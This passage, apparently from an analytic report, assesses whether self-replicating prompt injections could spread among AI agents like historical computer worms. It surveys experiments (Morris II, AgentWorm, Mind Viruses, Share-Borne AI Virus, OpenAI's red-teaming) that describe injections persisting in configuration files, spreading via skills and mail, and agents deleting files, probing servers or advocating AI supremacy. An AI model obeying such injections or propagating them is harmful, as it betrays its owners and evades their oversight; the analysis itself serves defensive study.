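In October the worm reached the tensorlake package, where it searched for cloud credentials and the configuration files of Anthropic's Claude. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, adds that this version deletes the victim's home directory if they cancel the stolen access keys. Weaver and colleagues had described this kind of payload in 2003, which does no damage unless somebody disturbs the worm. The worm was still an ordinary program that stole files, and it could spread without an AI agent following any instructions.

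### Flaws that produced no outbreak

A list of outbreaks makes worms look more predictable than they are, because it leaves out flaws that seemed just as suitable for a worm but led to no major outbreak. Security researchers call a flaw wormable if an attacker could use it to build a worm that spreads without any action by its victims.

In May 2019 Microsoft warned that a flaw in the Windows remote-desktop service, soon known as BlueKeep, could support a worm like WannaCry. Scans found nearly a million exposed machines, but no large outbreak followed. That November criminals used the flaw to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but their attack crashed many of the machines it hit and didn't spread by itself.

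Two other cases involve wireless devices. Broadpwn was a flaw in Broadcom Wi-Fi chips used in many iPhones and Android phones. Nitay Artenstein of Exodus Intelligence presented it in July 2017 with a demonstration worm that spread from chip to chip without anyone touching a phone. In April 2025 Oligo Security disclosed a set of flaws in AirPlay, Apple's system for sending sound and video to other devices, and showed that some would let an attack on a Mac or a wireless speaker spread to others on the same network. Neither disclosure led to a known outbreak.

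Patching is the most common explanation for why no BlueKeep worm appeared, but it left enough vulnerable machines for one to spread. Microsoft released fixes before any public exploit existed, even for versions of Windows it no longer supported, and the publicity must have persuaded many people to update. Scans months later still found several hundred thousand exposed machines, far more than the roughly 75,000 that Slammer infected or the 12,000 that Witty did.

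The crashes suggest that unreliability was another reason. A spy whose exploit fails may be able to try again later or pick someone else. But a worm has to succeed on one machine after another with nobody to correct it, and a host that crashes before passing on a copy is lost. A reliable BlueKeep exploit was hard to write, whereas WannaCry's makers could use an exploit that a government agency had already built and tested.

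Distance was probably an obstacle to worms that used the wireless flaws. An infected phone can attack only devices within range or on the same network, and a speaker usually stays in one place. To spread farther, such a worm would depend on people carrying phones and laptops from place to place. Artenstein's worm was also confined to the Wi-Fi chip, so an attacker who wanted the owner's messages would have needed further flaws to reach the rest of the phone.

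Attackers may also choose not to release a worm, because it draws attention to the flaw it uses and infects many machines they have no interest in. Someone with a working BlueKeep exploit could instead break into selected companies and stay there unnoticed, as most ransomware groups now prefer to do. This probably explains part of the gap, but it is hard to test because outsiders hear least about quiet intrusions. Several explanations also apply to BlueKeep at once. It was patched early, it was difficult to exploit, and skilled attackers had better uses for it. Nobody can say which of these prevented a worm, or whether it was luck.

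### Why attackers release worms

Premise 5 is that attackers have reason to use self-spreading attacks. Weaver and colleagues list motives including curiosity, pride, extortion, political protest and war. They call the Morris worm an experiment that escaped, but Spafford called its motive a mystery and doubted that anyone had started the worm by accident. ILOVEYOU began as a student's thesis proposal.

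In *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) considered more calculated uses for a million captured machines, such as flooding the servers that the internet's naming system depends on. A year later, Weaver and colleagues noted that no attacker had yet tried anything on that scale.

Worms have often been a poor way to make money, as WannaCry's ransom shows, and they attract police attention. Police arrested Smith six days after Melissa appeared, following a tip from America Online, though nobody has publicly identified who wrote Slammer.

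Shai-Hulud changes this calculation because the valuable credentials it steals also give access to the next set of packages, so the attacker doesn't have to give up profit to spread. Discovery also doesn't ruin the method, as it tends to with a phone exploit. Shai-Hulud relies on stolen keys and on scripts that run at installation, and it has returned several times since security companies first described it.

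A worm that spread through mail agents would have both advantages. The mailbox that supplies confidential documents also supplies the next recipients, and an attacker whose wording gets blocked can write another. This weakens Miessler's argument that a careful thief would rather stay quiet, but doesn't refute it, because someone after a particular company's documents still gains nothing by infecting thousands of strangers' agents.

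Premise 5 is probably true even if most attackers dislike worms, because one person can start an outbreak. At least two of the people who have done so were students. If writing an agent worm takes mostly persuasive text and patience, many more people could try it than could have written a BlueKeep exploit, including some with no sensible motive. But the premise is little help in predicting when a worm will appear. No worm exploited BlueKeep, even though it was well publicized and many machines were exposed, so a few years without an agent worm would not show that agents are safe.

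### The closest relative of an agent worm

A self-replicating prompt has to meet the same four conditions as the older worms. The table compares how each kind meets them.

| | Mail worm | Samy | Package worm | Agent worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Email attachment | Profile page | Package release | Text the agent reads |
| Execution | A person opens it | The visitor's browser runs it | A script runs at installation | The model follows it |
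| New hosts | Address book | Visitors to the victim's profile | Users of the victim's packages | Agents that read what this one writes |
| Copy | Exact | Exact | Exact | Text that a model reproduces |

Mail is the obvious way for an agent worm to spread. Like ILOVEYOU, a prompt injection in a mailbox could travel to people the victim knows, under the victim's name and with the victim's privileges. Weaver and colleagues point out that worms using local contact lists are hard to notice, because each infected machine contacts only a few others, which it would normally contact anyway. A worm that spread through agents answering their users' mail would be hard to notice for the same reason.

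Mail worms also spread more easily because so many people used the same software. Brock reports that 7 of the 20 federal agencies GAO contacted escaped widespread infection by ILOVEYOU, largely because they didn't use Microsoft Outlook. Most of today's agents likewise run on models from a few companies, although an injection that works on one model may fail on another.

Unlike an agent worm, ILOVEYOU needed a person to click, and some offices stayed nearly clean because their employees were suspicious. An agent worm has to get past a model's training instead. That training could be a stronger barrier than an office worker's judgment, but it is also more uniform. Wording that deceives one copy of a model has a good chance of deceiving the others, while colleagues differ and can warn each other.

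Samy exploited a flaw closer to the one in agents. MySpace wanted its users to write whatever they liked on their profiles, just as people want their agents to read whatever arrives, and in both cases the trouble comes when a program treats outside text as instructions. Samy also spread by leaving a copy where others would read it, as an injection in a shared document or customer database would have to.

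But a browser's scripting language has fixed rules, so a website can convert the characters that mark a script into harmless ones without changing the text visitors see. No such conversion exists for instructions written in ordinary English. MySpace also owned every infected profile and could clean them all at once. Microsoft or Salesforce could do something similar within its own service, but no single company could shut down an outbreak that spread from one company's agents to another's.

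Package worms resemble agent worms in their economics and in the trust they abuse, since the poisoned release comes from a maintainer the victim already relies on. Package worms are also a current threat, and coding agents install packages too. But while anyone who installs a poisoned package may lose passwords, only a person with publishing rights can infect others. Almost anyone with a mail agent can write to other people, so a larger share of an agent worm's victims could spread it.

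Mail worms are the closest precedent for predicting who gets infected next, because an agent that handles mail has its user's contacts, and they trust it as they would the user. Samy is a better guide to why the injection works. None of the three helps with the fourth condition, because their copies were exact, whereas an agent's model may reword the injected text or leave it out.

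## Prompts that copy themselves between agents

Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether an injection can pass through several agents when each one may reword it or leave it out. They measure how far it spreads in hops from one agent to the next. The experimenters usually plant the injection in the first agent, so a single hop shows only that this agent passed it on and a second agent accepted it. Later hops are better evidence of a worm because they depend on copies the agents produced.

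### Three demonstrations from 2024

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi named their worm Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988. They used it to attack email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones before drafting a reply. When an assistant retrieved the attacker's message, the model copied the prompt injected in it into the reply along with private data, and the recipient's assistant then stored that reply. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* describes a second version that hid the prompt in an image, which the assistant forwarded.

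An updated study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose email became public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in one configuration, about one in five messages written by the assistants compromised a new assistant. Over 20 hops, the rate at which assistants both copied the injection and carried out its harmful action stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

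Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's Prompt Infection spread between agents working together in one system. Agents in such systems often send each other free text. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that they do in 10 of 15 academic designs for financial trading with language models. In Agent Smith, Xiangming Gu and colleagues spread an altered image through a simulated population of up to a million agents.

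All three experiments ran in environments the researchers had built, and the software around the models did part of the copying. Morris II, for example, relied on a mail store that kept every message word for word.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

In 2026 researchers turned to software that people already used. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's files, command line and chat services. In April it had more than 40,000 active installations. It loads its standing instructions at the start of every session from ordinary text files, which the agent can edit. Once an injection is in one of these files, the model can't reliably tell it from the owner's instructions.

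*AgentWorm* tested whether an infected OpenClaw agent could get another agent to make such an edit. The infected agent shared a web page, recommended an add-on (called a skill in OpenClaw), or sent the injection directly in a chat. A trial succeeded only if the second agent wrote the injection into its configuration file, carried out the injected action after a restart, and included the injection in its reply to an ordinary request in a new chat. The researchers tried three harmful actions with each delivery method on five models, with 50 trials per combination, or 2,250 in total.

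The attack succeeded in 63% of them. Skills were the most effective route at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. The results also varied widely by model:

| Model | Stored the injection | Ran the harmful action | Passed the injection on | Did all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
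| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of trials in which the agent was a carrier, meaning it passed the injection on without running the harmful action. This share ranges from 7% for GLM-5 to 15% for Kimi-K2.5, which often refused to run commands it had already stored. Most worms up to 2003 also spread without a working payload. An owner whose agent has done no visible harm has little reason to look for an injection, and a company that counts only harmful actions will miss part of the spread.

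Allowing the infected agent up to three attempts per trial raised the success rate from 54% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 22% to 40% with Kimi-K2.5. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe from an attacker who can try again.

The researchers also ran 90 chains of agents, each capped at five hops. The chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. The skill chains came so close to the cap that we can't tell how far they would have gone without it. These tests appear to have used only Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the one that complied most often, so chains of Kimi-K2.5 agents would probably have been shorter.

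Hermes Agent, a program developed separately from OpenClaw, has the same weakness. It scans skills for malicious commands, and its scanner blocked the original attack every time. After the researchers adapted the attack, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5. Attacks succeeded in 91% of comparable trials with the same model on OpenClaw.

The laboratory setup made the attack easier in several ways. The agents communicated through a simple relay. In real chats, other messages make an injection less prominent, and a person might notice an odd request to change a configuration file. The researchers expect lower success rates and slower spread in practice. Their scripts had also installed the malicious skills beforehand, so the 82% may not account for some agents that would have refused to install one. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A sandbox that discarded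 changes to the configuration file stopped the attack completely.

### From one product to another

Any language model can read English, so an injection might spread between different products, whereas a program written to attack Windows usually can't run on a Mac. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested in May whether injections can spread this way. They attacked three open-source agent programs, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. These agents run at intervals and check a file for tasks. Once the injection was in that file, the next scheduled run sent it to other agents in a shared chat.

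After the first message, the attack needed no human action. It infected a chain of three agents on each program, and another chain of three that crossed from one program to another without adaptation. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both complied in every test, but Zha and Wang don't report how many tests they ran, and both models were already old. Their study is good evidence that an injection can cross between products, but it doesn't show how often one would.

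A prompt can spread between agents that aren't in the same chat. Suppose the office manager's agent reads a report from a supplier, saves notes on it in its memory, and a week later drafts a plan that a colleague's agent reads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated exchanges like this in 36 workplaces and private settings, each with 3 to 12 people. Every person had an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory, and the assistants read and wrote documents only when their users asked. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the longest chains had eight hops.

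These figures come from a version of the attack that uses the attacker's server. The infected assistant sends each new document to the server, which inserts a clean copy of the injection and returns the document. The researchers argue that the assistant still does the replicating, because it has to remember the goal and include it in the draft before the server can complete the copy. That is partly true, but a worm is supposed to spread without the attacker's help, and here the attacker's server takes part in every hop. Defenders can also block or shut down that one server. Without it, the assistants summarized, paraphrased or dropped parts of the injection, and the attack weakened with each hop.

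### Ideas that agents argue for

An attacker might also get agents to adopt a goal and promote it to others in their own words. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in two settings, with harmless and harmful goals. To find effective messages, they had a language model write candidates, tested how well each one spread, and had the model revise the best.

The first setting was a team of six coding agents that shared files and could message each other. One of them was told to spread an idea and could only send messages. After 30 turns, the others were warned that their contexts would soon be erased and given one last chance to write in their private memory files. A judge model scored each file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly advocated the idea.

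The ideas included concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over people. The harmless ideas generally spread more easily. AI supremacy infected teams running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In the worst of 20 trials, an agent probed the cloud server it was running on.

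Most of this spread came directly from the first agent, which could message the whole team. When it could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the others, the idea rarely spread beyond that teammate. The team experiment therefore shows that one agent can persuade several others, but it is weak evidence that the persuaded agents can pass the idea on.

The second setting tested longer chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then lost their contexts, so an infection could survive only in their files. Here Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to spread actions, from leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency in a file to deleting the user's files. For all four actions in the main test, they found a message that spread over five hops among agents running Haiku 4.5 and among agents running Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, the infection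 rate stayed roughly constant. They also tried to make a message that would steal secrets, but it never spread among agents running Haiku 4.5.

A chain of this kind is easier to sustain than one in *AgentWorm*. At each hop, the researchers ran a fixed number of encounters, often 20, divided among the agents infected so far. If only two of the 20 succeeded, the chain could continue with those two agents. The result is an average infection rate at each hop, and it doesn't mean that a single line of agents passed the message on five times without a failure.

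Susceptibility varied widely between models. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers planted the message in an agent's own instructions, the agent removed it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the team experiment, but it was about as susceptible to these messages as the smaller Haiku 4.5. So more capable models are not always safer, and a model that resists one harmful message may still be susceptible to another.

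Agents with a coding task were harder to infect than idle ones, and once infected, they often continued with the task without passing the message on. A mail agent with a full inbox might likewise be harder to infect and less likely to spread the message than the idle agents in this experiment, though it would also be in contact with many more agents it could infect.

### Copying by a single agent

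OpenAI is the most prominent company to report self-replicating prompts, which it disclosed on September 25, 2026, according to Cross. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) had introduced an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses in the company's models before release. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the self-replicating prompts in June 2026, while using this attacker to train GPT-5.6. The attacker had the additional goal of making a model repeat the injection where others could read it.

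CBINEWS describes three examples of agents copying an injected prompt. In the first, an agent answering an email followed a hidden instruction and quoted the entire message, including the injection, in its reply. In the second, an agent building a spreadsheet read a data set containing a false warning, then deleted its report and copied the attack into a file. In the third, an agent followed a series of related items away from the user's task and eventually forwarded the injected message on Slack.

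In each example, one agent reproduces the text, but no second agent reads the copy and reproduces it again. The hops in the third example, which OpenAI called "multi-hop", were successive reads by the same agent rather than transfers between agents. The first two examples used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and the third used GPT-5.5. CBINEWS gives no success rates, and OpenAI knew of no case outside its training environments.

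So OpenAI's examples don't demonstrate a worm, but they cover a case that *AgentWorm* didn't. The agents in *AgentWorm* could edit their own instructions and chat with strangers. OpenAI's agents were doing ordinary office work, and one copied an injection into an email without being able to rewrite its configuration. The email example also suggests that rewording may be less of an obstacle in email than elsewhere, because people often quote the message they are answering, so an exact copy in a reply would not look strange.

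### What a restart leaves behind

Code Red existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the server removed it. An agent also starts each session with an empty context, but its harness then loads the configuration and memory files. If an injection is in one of those files, it enters the context again.

*AgentWorm* also reports a separate test in which 90 infected agents were each restarted five times. The injection was still in the configuration file after every restart. Agents carried out the harmful action after 78% to 90% of the restarts, depending on the route. The owner could delete the injection, but only if they knew it was there.

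An injection spreads much more often from a file that the harness loads automatically. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with the message in such a file infected the next agent in 55% of encounters, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. Most of the second group never mentioned the message, because they didn't open the file or dismissed its contents. Zha and Wang report that models complied more often with text loaded as though it were the user's current request than with text loaded as background instructions, but give no percentages.

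An agent with no memory and no power to edit its instructions would be a poorer host for a worm, but the injection could still stay in its mailbox. Morris II persisted this way, in the store of old messages, and had no effect until a search happened to return it. A worm that depended on such searches would probably spread slowly and irregularly, and deleting one message might not remove it if replies had quoted it.

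### What changes on the way

An injection can lose some of its wording and still work, though often less well, whereas a few random changes to a program worm's code usually stop it from working. In *AgentWorm*'s chains, 96% of hops succeeded through skills and 86% through web pages, both of which carried a fixed text. The rate was 74% through direct messages, where each agent had to write the text out again, even though the attack included a check on the copy. As the text passed from agent to agent, it sounded less like an order and more like a suggestion, and its instructions became vaguer.

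An injection can also keep spreading after it has lost its original purpose. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a message about American dominance turned into a note about the stability of the Linux systems the agents ran on, and the agents passed it on just as often. This change would thwart an attacker who wanted to spread a political idea, but not one who only wanted to waste the agents' time.

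The messages that survived best told each agent to copy them word for word. They combined persuasion, which gets an agent to comply, with exact copying, which preserves the text for the next agent. Some attacks need hardly any persuasion because the mail store or the skill marketplace copies the text. Others rely entirely on persuasion, and their wording changes each time an agent passes them on.

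If every copy of a prompt is the same, a mail provider can search for it, as filters did for the original ILOVEYOU message. A message that each agent rewrites would get past that filter, but it spreads only if each new model follows its instructions, and some models refuse. Zha and Wang tried to make injections that both evade filters and spread reliably by searching for ones whose purpose survives summarizing and rewording. They report that this helped, but not by how much.

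Rewording can also produce a worm that spreads better. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran four of their messages for 20 hops. Two changed considerably, while the other two mostly remained identical to the originals. In follow-up tests with 50 encounters each, some of the altered versions spread better than the message they came from. No person wrote these versions, unlike the many versions of ILOVEYOU. The experiment was small, and it was artificial because the researchers erased all the agents' other files between hops, so it is too early to say whether the same would happen among working agents.

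### The evidence from Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of participants at its peak. If self-replicating prompts spread easily, we might expect to find them there. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts dated up to March 18, 2026. They removed a spam campaign that accounted for about half of the posts, then used keywords and a language model to narrow the rest down to about 2,000 apparent attempts to start something self-replicating, written by only about 400 accounts.

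The researchers then looked for later posts that shared links, unusual names, ten-word sequences or general meaning with these attempts. In almost every case, one account or a handful had written most of the matching posts. The most prominent attempt was an invitation for agents to post in a certain forum and to include the invitation in whatever they wrote afterwards. Seven accounts posting at the same steady rate produced most of the activity. A few other agents repeated the invitation, but it spread one hop at most, and nearly all of them stopped when the seven accounts did.

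A mock religion called Crustafarianism did somewhat better, as other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down. People who had heard about it may have told some of those agents to join. Its installation command overwrote the agent's instruction file, but agents other than the promoter made fewer than ten posts containing the command.

Experiments on a private copy of Moltbook support the same conclusion. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a group of agents fill it with posts, then searched for a post that would infect a reader and lead it to write another infectious post. They found some that infected the first reader, but none that spread to a second, even when the message was harmless. Other posts competed for the agents' attention, and agents trusted a public post less than a direct message. *Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions another 2026 study, of coding agents'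 skill files, in which an attack through social posts also failed to reach a second hop.

In the only exception, the infected post got an agent to run an ordinary installation script, which replaced the agent's instruction file. About 60% of attempts completed one hop with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, while the attack failed with Haiku 4.5. The script copies the text exactly, which avoids the problem of rewording. The attack needs an agent that can run programs from strangers, as many coding agents can, but a simple mail assistant can't.

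Moltbook is useful evidence because the agents, their owners and the distractions were real. Its main weakness is that a search for explicit requests to copy a message could miss subtler ones. A worm also gains unusually little from copying itself on Moltbook, because anyone can post where every agent may read it. An attacker who wants to reach thousands of agents can post thousands of times. A mail worm would gain more, because each infected agent would give it new contacts. The failure on Moltbook is therefore only weak evidence that an attack through private mail would fail too.

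### How limited is the risk?

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a "real but currently limited risk", partly because attackers seldom need them. In most teams of agents today, compromising one agent already gives access to the machine they all share. This is a good argument about teams of coding agents, but it will weaken as companies give different agents different permissions. An attacker might then have to go through several agents to reach one that handles payments.

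Another reason is that an effective message takes a lot of work to find and may fail on a different model. The work required is probably decreasing. Late in the project, the researchers gave the task to a coding agent, and it found a message that spread file deletion among Haiku 4.5 agents after their own search had failed to find one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also used an AI agent for most of its search. It is less clear whether one message can work on many models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* had to search separately for each model, whereas *AgentWorm* used the same fixed templates on five models and succeeded at least 40% of the time with each.

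The third reason is that harmful messages have to overcome a model's safety training, so improving that training against other attacks also helps here. The results for Sonnet 4.6 support this, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread in the researchers' tests. But an outbreak needs only enough agents that can reach each other and run a susceptible model, which their owners may have chosen because it was cheap.

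The conclusion therefore seems right for the models and networks that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. It applies less well to agents that install skills from a public marketplace. *AgentWorm* had its highest success rates there, and no agent had to pass the text on in its own words.

### Premise 3

Premise 3, that a redirected agent can deliver the same input to others, is true. Several groups have made agents do this on unmodified software that people use, across more than one product. In the laboratory, injections have passed through chains of several agents and survived restarts. The evidence is strongest where a skill, a web page or an outside server preserves the text, and weaker where each agent has to write it out again.

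There is less evidence for Premise 3 in agents that handle mail. Morris II spread through chains of assistants in an experiment with models that are now old, and OpenAI's more recent examples stop at the first copy. Nobody has publicly documented a self-replicating prompt that kept spreading among agents in real use. However, Premise 3 only requires that an agent can pass an injection on, regardless of how many other agents it then infects.

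## When an infection grows

Premise 4 is that each infected agent infects more than one other agent on average, so an injection keeps spreading instead of dying out after a few hosts.

### The reproduction number

At a reproduction number of 2, one infected host leads to two more, then four, then eight. At one half, 100 infected hosts lead to 50 more, then 25, and the infection dies out after about 100 new cases.

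The number of others a host infects depends on how many it contacts in a given time, how likely each contact is to cause an infection, and how long the host stays infected. Suppose the office manager's agent writes to five other agents a day, and each message has a one-in-ten chance of infecting its reader. If the infection lasts four days, the agent infects two others on average. If the manager removes the infection after one day, the average drops to one half. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* splits the chance of infection into the chances that the message arrives, that it has its intended effect, and that the infection persists.

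If the reproduction number is above one, an outbreak may reach a substantial share of a very large fleet of agents, but it may also end early because the first few hosts happen to infect no others. An outbreak reaches only a negligible share of the fleet when the number is below one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives both results.

### A model that fit Code Red and Slammer

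As an outbreak proceeds, more and more contacts are wasted on hosts that are already infected. Staniford and colleagues captured this for Code Red in one equation:

growth in *a* per hour = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and *K* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and compromises per hour at the start. *K* therefore depends on both how many machines it contacts per hour and what share of those contacts succeed. The share of machines still susceptible is 1 − *a*, so each infected machine compromises almost *K* others an hour when 1% are infected, but only a tenth of *K* when 90% are. The infected share follows an S-shaped curve, rising exponentially at first and then levelling off. The model assumes that the worm picks its targets at random, that *K* is the same for every machine, and that nobody patches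 or cleans any machines.

Code Red matched the curve fairly well on July 19, 2001, with a *K* of 1.8. When the worm became active again on August 1, its code was unchanged but *K* was only about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that administrators had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in between. Each infected machine was probing as many addresses as before, but fewer of the probes reached a vulnerable server.

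*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of about 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, for Slammer. These figures are rough, since a growth rate *K* of 1.8 per hour would imply that Code Red doubled in about 23 minutes. Like Code Red, Slammer chose addresses at random, and the same model fit its early spread extremely well.

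After about three minutes, Slammer stopped following the curve. Its traffic had filled many of the connections, so infected machines competed with each other for capacity. Some networks failed altogether.

Code Red also departed from the model because people fought back. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) noted that the worm's scanning declined in the last hours before its programmed stop, whereas the simple model allows only a rise or a plateau. They added the slowdown from congestion and the patching and filtering that removed both infected and still-healthy machines from the outbreak. Their model estimates that Code Red had infected about 60% of the vulnerable servers online by early evening, Greenwich time, compared with nearly all of them in the simple model. With Slammer, many sites were filtering the traffic within an hour, but by then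 the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

So the simple model describes the start of an outbreak well but tends to overstate how far it spreads by the end. It also works best for worms that choose targets at random, which an agent worm spreading through mail or shared documents would not do.

### Uneven networks

Some people and agents have far more contacts than others. On Moltbook, *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that a small group of agents started an exceptionally large number of interactions. *MoltGraph* (2026), which followed 11,874 agents there over 30 days, attributes 29% of all engagement to the top 1%. The role of connecting other agents was even more concentrated. Measured by how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others, the top 1% accounted for 46% to 65% of the total, depending on how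 the researchers drew the network.

An infection in such a network is more likely to die out early, because most hosts pass it to few others or none. If it reaches a well-connected host, it can spread much faster than expected from the average. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found this pattern when it enlarged its simulated workplaces to 30 assistants each. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the 20% that spread the infection most caused 69% of transmissions. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps.

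A few hosts can also distort the measured average. Among assistants infected early in these simulations, the reproduction number ranged from 1.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna to 2.1 with Kimi-K2.6. But the Kimi figure comes from only 25 assistants, one of which infected 19 others. Without that assistant, the figure would be about 1.4.

Averages can mislead in the other direction when there are different types of agent. Suppose each infected mail agent infects two document agents on average, and each infected document agent infects 0.8 mail agents. The infection grows by 60% with every round trip from mail agents to document agents and back, because 2 × 0.8 is 1.6, but someone who studied only the document agents would expect it to fade. *Compositional Threat Analysis* therefore estimates a separate figure for each pair of agent types and uses all the figures together to calculate whether an infection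 grows.

### Shared software and shared models

A worm also spreads faster when more of the hosts it contacts have the same flaw. Staniford and colleagues point this out for worms that scan at random, whose probes hit more vulnerable hosts when the flawed software is widely used. The same is true of a mail worm. If only a tenth of the manager's contacts use an agent that the injection can affect, the reproduction number is a tenth of what it would be if they all did.

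AI agents that share a model are the obvious equivalent of computers that share an operating system. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that 12 of the 15 trading designs it reviewed ran on the GPT-4 family, so an injection that works on those models could work on most of those designs.

Differences between operating systems often gave complete protection against infection. Code Red II, a separate worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, could take over machines running Windows 2000 but only crashed those running Windows NT. Differences between models seem to protect less. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested whether injections that had worked on one model also worked on others. Injections that had worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model tested, succeeded against the others 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those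 that had worked on DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who develops an injection against the most resistant model can therefore expect it to work on many less resistant ones.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study of a public competition, likewise found nearly identical texts that worked on several model families. It suggests that the weakness lies in something the major models share, such as the way companies train them to follow instructions. But neither study required an injection to copy itself, which is harder. The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* did have to spread. The separate searches for each model took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B, costing $1.71 in model calls, and 4,002 runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, costing $198.58. Even the higher cost would not deter many attackers.

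Agents that run on the same model may have different instructions, tools and tasks, so they are less uniformly vulnerable than a population of unpatched Windows servers. But adding a second model protects a population of agents less than adding a second operating system protected a population of servers.

Agents that share a model can also do harm together without infecting each other. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated a market in which many agents read the same fake headline about an investigation. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the price crashed in 92% of runs because nearly all of them sold at once. DeepSeek and Gemini also almost always sold on a false report of an attack on the White House, while GPT-5.6 Luna usually waited for confirmation. A mix of models would have softened the shock from the White House report, but not from the investigation headline, because all three tended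 to sell on that one. The reproduction number doesn't apply to these cases, since every agent gets the text directly from its source.

### AgentWorm's projection

*AgentWorm* extends its laboratory results to a population of 40,000 OpenClaw agents. It assumes that each agent contacts five others per interaction cycle and that each contact with a susceptible agent has a 63% chance of infecting it, the average success rate across all the paper's trials. At the start, each infected agent therefore causes 5 × 0.63 = 3.15 new infections per cycle. The figure is 2.0 if every agent runs Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 if every agent runs Minimax-M2.5.

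The paper's charts label this figure the reproduction number, but it covers only one cycle, and an infection can last much longer. The researchers assume that owners clear 5% of infections per cycle, as they might with occasional checks. Under that assumption, the modeled reproduction number over the whole life of an infection is between 21 and 32, depending on the language model.

A cleared agent immediately becomes susceptible again. The infection therefore settles at a level where new infections and clearances balance. If *g* is the share of infections cleared per cycle, the settled share of infected agents is

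1 − [−ln(1 − *g*)] / ln(1 + 3.15)

When owners clear 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infected share comes to about 96% of all agents. When they clear half, it is still about 51%. With one contact per cycle instead of five, clearing half would end the outbreak.

Zou and colleagues objected to using epidemic models of this type for ordinary worms, because an administrator who cleans a machine usually patches it too, which makes it immune. The objection is weaker for agents, because an owner who deletes the injection from a configuration file still has the same language model, which may accept the same injection again. These epidemic models stop being appropriate once owners also change something that prevents reinfection.

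### How many immune agents would stop it?

*AgentWorm* doesn't calculate how many agents would have to be immune for the infection to die out, but the answer follows from its model with a little arithmetic. Suppose a share *s* of agents is immune and scattered at random through the population. Of the 3.15 infections that each infected agent would otherwise cause per cycle, only 3.15 × (1 − *s*) then happen. After one cycle, 100 infected agents have become 100 × [1 + 3.15(1 − *s*)], and owners clear a share *g* of these. The infection shrinks if fewer than 100 are left, which is the case when

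3.15(1 − *s*) < *g* / (1 − *g*)

If owners clear half of all infections per cycle, the right-hand side is 1, and about 68% of agents have to be immune. If they clear only 5%, the right-hand side is about 0.053, and about 98% have to be immune.

| Infections cleared per cycle | Immune share needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 75% | 5% |

Partial immunity is nearly useless in this model when cleanup is slow, because each infected agent has many cycles to find the few agents still susceptible. Faster cleanup helps modestly at first and then a great deal. If owners cleared 76% of infections per cycle, no agent would have to be immune to keep the infection from growing.

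Here, an agent is immune if it neither keeps the injection nor passes it on. An agent that cannot change its own configuration file would be immune to this attack. A company that only blocked dangerous commands would add nothing to *s*, because its agents would still be carriers, which are not immune.

### How realistic are the inputs?

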